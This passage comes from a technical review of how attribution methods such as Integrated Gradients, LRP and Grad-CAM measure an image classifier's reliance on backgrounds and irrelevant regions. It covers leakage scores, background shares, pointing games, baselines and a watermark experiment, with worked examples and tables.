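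Real networks end up with logits of different sizes, so this affects comparisons between them. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can reduce its loss further just by enlarging its logits, so longer training may raise the leakage score even if the null block's share of the attribution stays constant. A training penalty on gradients tends to have the opposite effect. If the score falls under such a penalty, the network may have become less sensitive to the null block in particular, or to the whole image. In the 2024 paper's supplement, a standard ResNet-18 has a higher leakage score than the standard MLP, but without knowing the size of their logits, we can't tell which network gives the null block more weight relative to the digit.

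Yang and colleagues define f with one output per class, but the formula doesn't specify which class to use. The usual choice would be the logit of the predicted class, but if a null pixel adds 3 to every logit, the leakage score is 3 whichever logit we choose, even though the probabilities don't change, because the softmax cancels the common factor. Attributing the difference between the two highest logits would avoid this, since anything that raises both equally drops out. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), by the same group, lists the choice of which prediction to explain among the factors that make evaluations of attribution methods less reliable.

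### Normalised scores and signed sums

We can remove the dependence on scale by dividing the norm of the null attributions by the norm of all the attributions in the image. This requires the path on which everything brightens together, so that the digit gets attributions too. In the example with two null features, the attributions are 1, 2 and −2, and their norm is 3. The normalised score is 2.83/3, or 0.94, and halving the logits doesn't change it.

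| Measure | f = s + 2(n₁ − n₂) | All logits halved |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Norm of null attributions | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Normalised score | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Signed sum of null attributions | 0 | 0 |

A normalised score makes it fairer to compare two networks, but it can fall because the digit's attributions grew while those of the null block stayed the same. It also doesn't detect cancellation, so a reader who saw 0.94 would probably conclude that the null block dominates the decision, even though removing the block changes nothing.

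The signed sum, which adds the null attributions without squaring them, does detect cancellation, since it gives 2 − 2 = 0. When only the null block changes along the path and the digit stays present, completeness makes this sum equal to the change in the logit from blanking the block. IG is then unnecessary, because the difference between running the network with the null block and without it is the same number. The equality fails if the path brightens the whole image at once. In the example with one null feature, the sum on that path is 0.5, although blanking n changes the output by 1.

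The norm alone is a poor measure of this net effect. For example, an image might have a leakage score of 3.657 and 100 white pixels in its null block, all with attributions of the same magnitude, about 0.37. The null block would add almost 37 to the logit if all the attributions were positive, but nothing if half were negative. A shift of 37 would probably change the predicted class of many images.

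The signed sum shouldn't replace the norm, however. It is zero for the function with two null features, even though hiding only n₁ would turn a positive output negative. That sensitivity matters to anyone studying what happens when an object covers part of the background. It is also better to average the absolute values of the signed sums over images, because a rise in one image can otherwise offset a fall in another. The most informative report would include the norm, the signed sum and the typical gap between the two highest logits. A large norm with a small sum suggests cancellation. If the sum is large compared with the gap, the null block can decide the class.

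### What a positive score shows

IG also satisfies the axiom that a variable gets zero attribution if the function doesn't depend on it. So if the null block has a positive score, the logit must depend on the block's pixels somewhere on the path from the baseline to the image. But the points on the path are mostly images with dimmed or missing blocks, which the network never saw in training, and the dependence may be weaker at the image itself.

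Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that the network relies on the null block to make its predictions. The 2026 paper defines "feature leakage" as a classifier's reliance on uninformative artifacts. Shah and colleagues had coined the term for a property of gradients, and by their definition a network can show leakage without relying on the null block. Under the 2026 definition, an attribution score isn't enough to prove leakage without evidence that the predictions depend on the block.

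The best evidence on that point comes from Shah and colleagues, whose networks kept almost all their predictions when the null block was blacked out. That result is consistent with a score of 3.6, because the null pixels' contributions might cancel out, be too small to change the predicted class, or raise all the logits together. The two results also come from different networks, and neither group reports both measurements for the same network.

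The reading Yang and colleagues favour is still possible. They describe the null block as irrelevant but "persistent", and the function max(0, s + n − 1) shows how a persistent feature could matter. If n is 1 in every image, it cancels the −1 and the function always equals max(0, s). A network could have learned to use the null pattern as this kind of constant. The pattern would carry no information about the label, but blanking it would reduce the output from 1 to 0. For such a network, a positive leakage score would correctly indicate reliance on the block. The blanking result makes it unlikely that Shah and colleagues' networks depended on the block so heavily.

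The 2024 paper's framework is closer to the blanking test than to the leakage score. It assumes that one can estimate the attribution of a set of features as the drop in the logits when those features are removed. For the function with two null features, that drop is zero, while the leakage score is 2.83. The paper also calls a feature robust if its attribution is similar across images. A null pixel that added 2 to the logit in every image would be robust by that definition, but would still contribute 2 to the leakage score. So the score doesn't measure the effect of removing the null block or the inconsistency the paper aims to reduce.

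The 2026 paper does test behaviour for other faults. To show that a CIFAR-10 classifier relied on a logo deliberately added to half of one class's training images, it compares accuracy on that class without the logo (94.42%) and with it (100%). For BlockMNIST, it reports only overall accuracy and the leakage score. Its repair method already needs a cleaned copy of at least one image, which would have allowed a similar comparison.

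## Measures for photographs: shares of attribution inside and outside the object

A photograph has no null block, so someone has to mark the region that is supposed to be irrelevant, usually by drawing a mask or box around the object and treating everything outside it as background. Leakage measures for photographs compare the attribution map with that outline. Counting attribution outside the outline as leakage assumes that a good classifier gains nothing from the background, which is often doubtful.

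### The share of attribution on the background

The most direct measure is the share of the attribution that falls on the background. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used it in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* to study the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a network's weights. They computed IG maps for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They then marked the background in each image with a segmentation network, DeepLabV3, and measured the percentage of the attribution that fell there. Networks trained with larger learning rates had a smaller share of their attribution on the background.

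The paper doesn't specify how it treats negative attributions. If we take absolute values, the measure is

$$\text{background share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} |A_i|}{\sum_{i} |A_i|}$$

where A_i is the attribution of pixel i and B is the set of background pixels.

Suppose an object fills 25% of an image and receives 60% of the absolute attribution. The background share is then 40%. A uniform map, which gives every pixel the same weight, would have a background share of 75%, so this map favours the object. Per pixel, the object gets 4.5 times as much attribution as the background. But if the object filled 60% of the image, a uniform map would also have a background share of 40%. The background share therefore means little without the object's size, and averages over photographs with objects of different sizes are hard to compare. Barsbey and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing networks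 on the same datasets.

Like the normalised leakage score, the share doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and it has the same weaknesses.

Errors in the mask matter too, especially in small images. An object of 16 by 16 pixels fills a quarter of a CIFAR image, and 60 of its 256 pixels lie on its edge. A mask one pixel too tight all round would put those 60 pixels in the background. Barsbey and colleagues observed that networks trained with large learning rates tend to highlight the contours of objects, where such an error would change the score.

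They interpret a lower share as less use of the background. Their better evidence for the effect of the learning rate comes from MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset where they could test behaviour. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. The digit matches the photograph's class in 90% of the training images but is unrelated to it in the test images. A ResNet18's test accuracy ranged from 26% to 48% and was higher at larger learning rates. This suggests, without relying on attribution maps, that the larger rates made the network rely less on the digit.

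### Counting only positive attributions

Ignoring negative attributions, as many measures do, can change the result a lot. In both maps below, the object has 60 units of absolute attribution and the background has 40.

| | Object | Background | Background share, absolute | Background share, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | +45 and −15 | +10 and −30 | 40% | 18% |
| Map 2 | +30 and −30 | +40 and 0 | 40% | 57% |

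The positive-only share is 10/55 for the first map and 40/70 for the second. Summing the signed attributions would not give a usable share. In the first map, the object sums to 30 and the background to −20, so the total is 10 and the background's share is −200%.

Positive-only shares show where the evidence for a class lies, but they can miss a model's reliance on a region that lowers the logit. In the earlier suppressor example, the attributions were 1.5 and −0.5. If we treat the noise input as the background, its share is 25% of the total absolute attribution but zero when we count only positive values, even though the model relies on it.

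Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so comparing a Grad-CAM share with an absolute share for IG would partly reflect how the two treat negative attribution.

### Energy inside a box, and the pointing game

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced the share inside a box under the name "energy-based pointing game":

$$\text{proportion} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} L_i}{\sum_{i} L_i}$$

L_i is the map's value at pixel i, which is never negative in this kind of map. Arras and colleagues (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use the same ratio with a mask instead of the box and call it relevance mass accuracy. Either measure equals one minus the background share when it uses the same region and treats signs the same way.

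A box inflates the map's score because its corners contain background. If the box around the object in our example covers 40% of the image, 15% of the image is background inside the box. If the background's 40 units of attribution were spread evenly, 8 of them would fall inside the box, and the score would rise from 60% to 68%. A uniform map's score would also rise, from 25% to 40%. *Score-CAM* acknowledges that segmentation masks would be more accurate.

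Scores for the same method also vary between papers. *Score-CAM* reports that more than 60% of its method's energy falls inside the box, but *IS-CAM* (2020) measured about 43% for the same method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, on each of three networks. Five other methods, including Grad-CAM, scored within a percentage point of Score-CAM on every network. If the boxes covered 43% of the image on average, a uniform map would have scored as well, so the score is hard to interpret without the average box size.

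The original pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest value in each map. The map is a hit if that pixel lies inside the object's box and a miss otherwise, and the score is the proportion of hits. The result doesn't depend on how the rest of the attribution is distributed, so the map in our example, with a background share of 40%, could be either a hit or a miss.

This happens with real maps. *G-CAME* (2023) evaluated explanations of object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. D-RISE, one of the explanation methods, scored hits 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of its energy was inside the box. *CAMERAS* (2021) suggests that the measure ignores precision because early maps were too crude for a finer one. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a stricter version that counts every pixel above a threshold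 as a hit or a miss.

### Ranking and overlap

Arras and colleagues also define relevance rank accuracy, the fraction of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the object's mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. This equals one minus the top-k fraction from the BlockMNIST experiments, with k set to K.

Their dataset, CLEVR-XAI, contains questions for a network to answer about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. On questions that the network answered correctly, IG had an average rank accuracy of 0.53 and LRP had 0.72. IG did better, at 0.65, when the marked region was larger than 1,000 pixels. LRP leads here but failed on BlockMNIST, so doing well on one network and one kind of image doesn't make a method reliable elsewhere.

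Even in artificial scenes, researchers have to decide which regions count as relevant. Arras and colleagues score some of the maps twice, first with a mask of the object the question is about and then with a mask of every object. To find "the small sphere", a network may have to compare it with the large one, so attribution on the large sphere could be correct. It would count as leakage only under the first mask.

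We can also turn the map into a region and compare it with the mask. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together. Suppose we keep the top 15% of pixels in our example, and two thirds of them lie on the object. The overlap is 10% of the image and the union is 30%, so the IoU is 0.33. Even if all the selected pixels were on the object, the IoU would be 15/25, or 0.6, because the selected region is smaller than the object.

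Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, compared attribution methods on ImageNet with the pointing game and two kinds of IoU. Their own method, Spectral IG, changes the path of IG so that the coarse structure of the image appears before the fine detail. AGI, a competitor, starts its path from an adversarial example. A segmentation model called SAM 2 supplied the masks. These are the results for a network called VGG16:

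| Method | Pointing game | IoU with box | IoU with SAM 2 mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.633 | 0.465 | 0.212 |
| AGI | 0.619 | 0.482 | 0.208 |
| Spectral IG | 0.663 | 0.468 | 0.243 |

AGI is the best of the three methods by box IoU and the worst by the other two measures. (According to the paper's text, Spectral IG ranks first by box IoU on two of three networks, but in the paper's table AGI is ahead on two.) Which method appears to leak least can therefore depend on the measure.

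Kim and colleagues present these results and pixel-removal tests as evidence of faithfulness. The removal tests are relevant to what the classifier relies on, but agreement with a box or a mask shows only that the map highlights what a person would call the object.

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested attribution maps for video classifiers on instructional videos in which annotators had marked when each step of a task takes place. They measured the share of positive attribution that fell within the marked step. Integrated gradients (IG) scored between 0.500 and 0.502 on three networks, about the same as random maps, which scored between 0.500 and 0.501.

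But when Trędowicz and colleagues removed and restored frames in the order given by the maps, IG did much better than chance. On their middle-sized network, its score for frames was 0.138, against −0.018 for random maps. IG gave high attribution to frames that affected the prediction, but not preferentially to frames inside the marked step. Frames outside the step can affect the prediction because the videos are sorted by task, such as opening a champagne bottle, and a bottle on a table can reveal the task before the step begins.

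### Grids and mosaics

An experimenter can also build an image whose parts have known labels, instead of relying on a mask. In the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), the input is a grid of photographs from different classes. The experimenter attributes the logit of one class and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of that class. With four photographs, a uniform map scores 25%.

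Arias-Duart and colleagues use mosaics of four photographs, two from the target class and two from other classes. Their Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs, so a uniform map scores 50%. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that this is precision, the proportion of positive predictions that are correct, and adds measures that also use negative attribution.

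Knowing the label of each photograph in a grid doesn't tell us how much the classifier relies on it, because the network takes the whole grid as input and any part can influence any logit. For example, a network might give each of four photographs a score for "cat" and average the scores to get the logit. If the cat photograph scores 8, a dog 2, a car 0 and a plane −2, the logit is 2. Setting the dog's score to zero lowers the logit to 1.5, so a faithful map would give the dog some attribution. Its GridPG score would be 8/10, or 80%, while an unfaithful map that put all its attribution on the cat would score 100%.

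In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021), Arias-Duart and colleagues look for pairs of classes with low Focus scores and treat the attribution errors as biases of the model. In one mosaic, part of the attribution for "peacock" fell on the head of an iguana, where a large round scale was clearly visible. In a mosaic with a higher score, that scale was hard to see. The network may well be confusing the scale with the eyespot on a peacock's feather. The map alone can't confirm this, but covering the scale and checking whether the peacock logit falls would test it.

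A low score on a grid can mean that the attribution method is bad or that the network confuses two classes. Rao and colleagues changed the network to separate these two causes. In their DiFull test, described in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that produces the logits. The logit from the cat photograph's classification head depends only on that photograph, so any attribution that the other photographs receive is an error of the method.

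No choice of images can guarantee that a network ignores a region. Even the null block in BlockMNIST is connected to the logits, so a network may respond to it. Only cutting that connection rules out a response for every possible input.

Rao and colleagues also use a milder version, DiPart. The convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each head receives only the features at the position of its own photograph. The separation is partial because features near a border still depend on some pixels from the neighbouring photograph. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) reports results very similar to those of DiFull, with slight differences for some methods, mostly for maps computed at the pixel level.

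IG passes DiFull automatically, because it assigns no attribution to pixels that the logit doesn't depend on. Grad-CAM can fail, because it applies one weight to a whole feature map, including the parts that belong to disconnected photographs. DiFull is therefore good for detecting methods that assign attribution to disconnected pixels, but IG's perfect score doesn't explain why IG highlights the background of an ordinary photograph, where every pixel is connected to the logit.

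### Relative foreground sensitivity

We can also measure reliance on the background without an attribution map. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise to either the object or the background and recorded how often the classifier was still right. They used RIVAL10, their collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, in which paid workers had outlined the objects.

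Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

The RFS is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Its denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy. For example, accuracies of 90% and 70% average 80%. Since no accuracy can exceed 100%, two accuracies with this average can differ by at most 40 points, so the RFS is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Accuracies of 60% and 40% also differ by 20 points, but they average 50%, where the gap could have been 100 points, so the RFS is only 0.2. This correction allows classifiers to be compared even if they differ in how well they tolerate noise.

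Most classifiers were more sensitive to the object than to the background, but many individual photographs were exceptions. Moayeri and colleagues also computed the RFS of single images, using the probability of the correct class instead of accuracy. For ships and birds, noise on the background often lowered this probability more than noise on the object did. All the classifiers were over 90% accurate on clean images, so poor training doesn't explain these exceptions.

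Region size can affect RFS, because noise of a given strength does more total damage to a larger region, and backgrounds are often large. However, repeating the analysis with the total amount of noise held equal gave similar results. RFS also rose with the strength of the noise for transformers, a family of networks that compare patches of an image with one another, but hardly changed for ResNets. Noise can do harm by adding misleading patterns as well as by hiding useful ones, so a fall in accuracy when noise is added to the background shows that the classifier responds to the background, but not that the original background was helping.

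RFS still has a clear advantage over the background share as a measure of reliance, because it rests on an intervention. The trends that Moayeri and colleagues found with noise didn't show up when they looked at attribution maps alone. (One of these trends, a lower RFS in adversarially trained ResNets, complicates the BlockMNIST results on adversarial training.)

### Is the background irrelevant?

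Some CIFAR-100 labels, such as sea, forest and cloud, name things that a segmentation network may leave as background. More often the background is a good clue to the label, like the field around a horse, and a classifier that uses it should have a high background share.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that classifiers can classify images without any features a person would recognise. They say that a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no meaningful features. To find such regions in CIFAR-10, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its prediction, until 5% of the pixels were left. A ResNet18 had the following accuracies:

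| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people who tried to classify the selected pixels averaged 19.2%, where guessing would give 10%.

On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that removes pixels in batches. The Inception v3 network needed only 9% of an image on average to be 90% confident, and the sufficient pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

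Carter and colleagues conclude from the retrained networks that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals about the classes. The high accuracy of those networks is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the search used the original network's prediction to choose the pixels in both the training and test images. The positions of the surviving pixels could therefore reveal the prediction. If the search tended to keep pixels at the top for cats and at the bottom for dogs, a new network could distinguish the two classes from the positions alone, without using colour. Kim and colleagues mention the same problem in tests that delete pixels, where the shape of the deleted area can reveal information.

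A second ResNet18, trained on full images, recognised only 25.8% of the subsets that the first classified almost perfectly, which fits this suspicion. Carter and colleagues offer a different explanation, that CIFAR-10 contains many separate patterns and each network learns its own. The random subsets avoid the problem because random positions can't reveal the class. The 51.3% result shows that even scattered pixels carry a good deal of information about the label, but those pixels come from the object as well as the background.

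The locations of the selected pixels also depend on the search algorithm. On ImageNet, the pixels clustered along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign of heavy reliance on backgrounds. But the faster search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the slower search did not. Both searches found sufficient pixels, so an image evidently contains several sufficient sets, and the algorithm affects which one it finds.

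A region can also be sufficient for an output without the model relying on it. Suppose the output is f = max(s, n), where s represents the object, n represents the background, and both equal 1. The background alone gives the full output of 1, but removing it while the object is present changes nothing. Likewise, a network could confidently predict "pizza" from a plate and a table alone and still recognise the pizza well without them.

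The noise experiments of Moayeri and colleagues are more direct evidence that classifiers rely on backgrounds, because they altered only the background.

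## When leakage comes from the attribution method and not from the model

Classifiers do rely on backgrounds, but an attribution map can also highlight a background that the classifier hardly uses. Integrated gradients (IG) can do this because of its path or baseline, and several methods tend to highlight bright or sharply outlined regions regardless of what the network has learned about them. Attribution to suppressor variables can look like the same error, but the map is correct in that case because the model does use those variables.

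### Gradients from the flat part of the path

Integrated gradients (IG) sums gradients along a path to the image, so it captures gradients that have vanished by the end of the path. But it also includes gradients from the part of the path where the logit has already flattened out.

To measure how much this second part contributes, Miglani and colleagues split the path where the logit has completed 90% of its total rise and computed the attributions for each part separately. By completeness, the attributions from the later part add up to only 10% of the rise, but individually they were large. The table gives averages over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with size measured by the L2 norm.

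| Network | Where the split falls along the path | Size of later attributions ÷ size of earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 28% | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.73 |

If the attributions are large but their sum is small, the positive and negative ones must mostly cancel. The logit barely changes as the whole image brightens, but it would change if only some of the pixels did, and the gradient measures this sensitivity to individual pixels.

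The later attributions also looked noisier. On Inception v3, their cosine similarity to the earlier ones was only 0.26, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The full IG map was more similar to the later attributions (0.88) than to the earlier ones (0.63). So an ordinary IG map can mostly reflect a part of the path where the network's output hardly changes.

Miglani and colleagues suggest keeping only the earlier part, which they call Split IG. Its attributions still add up to 90% of the change in the logit, and they ranked pixels better than full IG's when the researchers blanked pixels in order of attribution. Explaining the probability instead of the logit sometimes has a similar effect, because the softmax shrinks the gradient when the probability is close to 1. If the output flattens at a probability of 60%, though, much of the later gradient remains.

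### Large gradients on irrelevant pixels, and Guided IG

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) examined why the straight line collects so much noise. It found that the gradient's length was an order of magnitude greater than the slope of the output along the path. Most of the gradient therefore describes changes to the image that don't occur along the path. At a typical point on the line, a tiny step sideways leads to an image with a much higher or lower score.

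Kapishnikov and colleagues found that these sideways gradients tend to be correlated along the path, instead of pointing in different directions at different points and averaging out. Irrelevant pixels can then build up large attributions even though together they add almost nothing to the output.

Their repair, Guided IG, replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the network:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient for every pixel.
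2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values. Add to each one's attribution its gradient times the distance it moved.
4. Compute the gradients again at the new point, and repeat until every pixel matches the image.

Each pixel changes when the output is relatively insensitive to it. A pixel with a large gradient changes later, and its gradient may shrink as the rest of the image fills in. Completeness still holds, as it does for any path from the baseline to the image.

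The steps are a cheap approximation to minimising

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right| d\alpha$$

where γ is the path. This is the total of all the contributions along the path, with their signs removed. Completeness fixes the signed total, so the only way to reduce the unsigned one is to avoid contributions that cancel. In effect, Guided IG looks for a path with little cancellation.

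Such a path can stray far from the straight line, through images that resemble nothing in the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this with anchors, points on the straight line that the path has to pass through. More anchors keep the path closer to the line but make it more likely to hit the steep regions that Guided IG was supposed to avoid.

A map with less cancellation is cleaner but not necessarily more faithful. If two background patches have strong effects that cancel, a method that hides both effects leaves out part of how the network behaves. The order in which the pixels change also affects the attributions. In the earlier toy function of a signal and a null feature, whichever feature changed last received the whole output. Guided IG leaves the pixels with large gradients until late, so some of the concentration in its maps probably comes from that order.

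Kim and colleagues compared Guided IG with IG in a test that adds and removes pixels in order of attribution. Guided IG did better on all three ImageNet networks but worse on two of three networks trained on photographs of pets.

### Spectral IG

Kim and colleagues' own method, Spectral IG, changes the path without consulting the network. It starts with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the difference between the image and the baseline. The SVD writes this difference as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. In photographs, the largest patterns tend to carry the broad layout, and the smallest carry fine texture and noise. The path brings in the large patterns first:

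$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here σᵢ is the size of pattern i, uᵢ and vᵢ are its column and row, and φᵢ rises from 0 to 1 as the pattern is added. With the paper's settings, each pattern takes 40% of the path to appear fully. The largest appears between α = 0 and 0.4, a pattern half that size between 0.3 and 0.7, and the smallest between about 0.6 and 1. If each pattern took the whole path, they would all grow together and the method would be ordinary IG.

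The idea behind Spectral IG is that networks react erratically to fine patterns. Ordinary IG introduces those patterns from the first step, before the image contains a recognisable object, and adds up the erratic gradients from then on. Spectral IG introduces coarse patterns first and fine ones later. This order can't fully explain its results, because three other coarse-to-fine decompositions scored lower in the same pixel tests.

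The localisation results are averages over three ImageNet networks. Blur IG is an older method whose path runs from a blurred copy of the image to the sharp one.

| Method | Pointing game | IoU with SAM 2 mask | IoU with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.584 | 0.197 | 0.481 |
| Guided IG | 0.604 | 0.199 | 0.437 |
| Blur IG | 0.648 | 0.217 | 0.484 |
| Spectral IG | 0.669 | 0.232 | 0.492 |

All four methods explained the same networks, so the differences between the rows come entirely from the methods. A researcher who switched from IG to Spectral IG would see attribution move towards the object even though the network had not changed.

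We can't tell from that which row is closest to the truth. Kim and colleagues say that the mathematical argument for their path doesn't establish faithfulness, and they base that claim on their experiments. But agreement with a mask or a box doesn't test faithfulness. A fairer test would include networks deliberately trained to use the background, for which a good map should assign attribution to the background.

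### Choosing a baseline for photographs

With a black baseline, IG gives black pixels an attribution of exactly zero, in photographs as in BlockMNIST. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) that IG does visibly worse when many of the important pixels are black.

When a photo shows a black dog on a lawn, the dog's pixels hardly change along the path from a black image, while the lawn brightens around them. Almost all the attribution therefore falls on the lawn, even if the network recognises the dog only by its outline. This is reasonable relative to the baseline, because brightening the lawn turns a black rectangle into a picture of a dog, but it isn't evidence that the network associates this breed with grass.

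Expected Gradients avoids the problem by averaging IG over many baselines drawn from the training images, so no single colour is always left out. According to Yang and colleagues, it often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. One plausible reason is that almost every background pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of a random training photograph. The map then includes the effect of replacing a beach or a kitchen with the lawn. It is hard to tell by eye whether a map overstates the background or the network uses it.

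Yang and colleagues prefer baselines that the network treats much like the image. Their method, Local Path Integration, groups the training images by the logits they produce, takes representative images from the group that the input belongs to, and averages IG over the paths from them. They motivate it with a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5) and at (4, 4) the same rule applies, and x₁ has three times the weight of x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

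| Input | IG of x₁ | IG of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At the first point, IG ranks x₂ higher because most of the path lies in the region where x₂ has the larger weight. Yang and colleagues call this ranking misleading. It does misrepresent how the function behaves near (1.5, 1.5), but it correctly describes how the output rose from 0 to 6.

Local baselines can hide a network's reliance on the background. If the image shows a horse in a field, the images with similar logits will mostly be horses in fields too. Many background pixels then change little between baseline and image, so the field gets little attribution however much the network relies on it. The map would look misleadingly clean, as it did earlier with the baseline that kept the null pattern.

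Kim and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters by running the same pixel test on a ResNet18 with 500 ImageNet photographs. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

IG's score nearly doubles when a blurred copy replaces the black image as the baseline. Kim and colleagues correctly present the table as evidence that their method is robust to the choice of baseline. But with a blurred baseline, IG almost catches up with Spectral IG, so much of the new path's advantage seems to come from compensating for a poor baseline.

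### The watermark experiment

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was much more common in one of the classes. Many people took this as proof that attribution maps can expose shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to its meaning.

The missing piece was a comparison. Nobody had checked whether the maps would also highlight a watermark that told the network nothing. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran that check on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the dataset:

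- In the first, no image has a watermark.
- In the second, a translucent pale logo with some text covers part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helps to predict the label.
- In the third, the same watermark appears on 50% of the images of each class, so it carries no information about the label.

They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random starting points and five random splits of the data. They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image (50% for guessing).

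| Training data | Tested with watermark tied to class | Tested with watermark unrelated to class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark tied to class | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Watermark unrelated to class | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the first row had learned the shortcut. Their score fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the label, whereas the networks in the second row did about equally well on all three tests.

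#### How much attribution the watermark received

Clark and colleagues then took test images without a watermark, made a watermarked copy of each, and computed attribution maps for both copies. They used five methods: IG, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a randomised relative of IG) and Deconvolution, which passes a signal back through the network and keeps only its positive part at each ReLU. For each map they calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

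$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average } |A_i| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average } |A_i| \text{ over the whole image}}$$

An RIW of 1 means the watermark's pixels receive as much attribution as the average pixel, and an RIW of 2 means they receive twice as much. Unlike the background share, RIW corrects for the size of the region. The RIW figures here are averages for watermarked cat images, and those for dogs are slightly lower.

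| Method | Watermark tied to class in training | Watermark unrelated to class | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| IG | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.97 and 1.24 for every method and every kind of network. All five methods therefore highlighted the watermark on all three kinds of network, including the two that could not have learned it as a shortcut. The scores were highest for networks that had never seen a watermark.

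An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, scored 1.79. This is one reason Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning how strongly something stands out in the image through its brightness or edges. They found similar results when the watermark's position varied.

#### How little class dependence mattered

The presence of a watermark in a test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. For the networks trained with watermarks, only 2% or 3% of the variation was explained by whether the watermark predicted the class. The difference was in the expected direction and statistically significant for every method.

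These small percentages somewhat understate the effect, because the calculation appears to pool images with and without a watermark, and training can hardly affect the watermark score of an image that has no watermark. Based on the reported averages and standard errors, class dependence would explain roughly 11% of the variation in IG scores and roughly 19% of the variation in LRP-αβ scores among watermarked cat images.

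Even so, the effect is too small to be much use in practice. Suppose an auditor knew the average IG scores of both kinds of network, 1.89 and 1.72, and classified a network by whether one image scored above or below the midpoint. If the scores follow a bell curve, the auditor would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Real auditors are worse off because they rarely have a second network trained on data with the shortcut removed.

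#### Inverted colours

The results so far show that a region can receive attribution without being informative. They are weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent what the network relies on, because a network can respond to a watermark that carries no information. When watermarks unrelated to the class appeared on half of the test images, the AUROC of networks that had never seen a watermark fell from 89.8% to 87.1%, so some of the attribution on the watermark probably reflected a real effect on the output. Clark and colleagues had two copies of every test image and could have measured that effect from the change in the logit between the copies.

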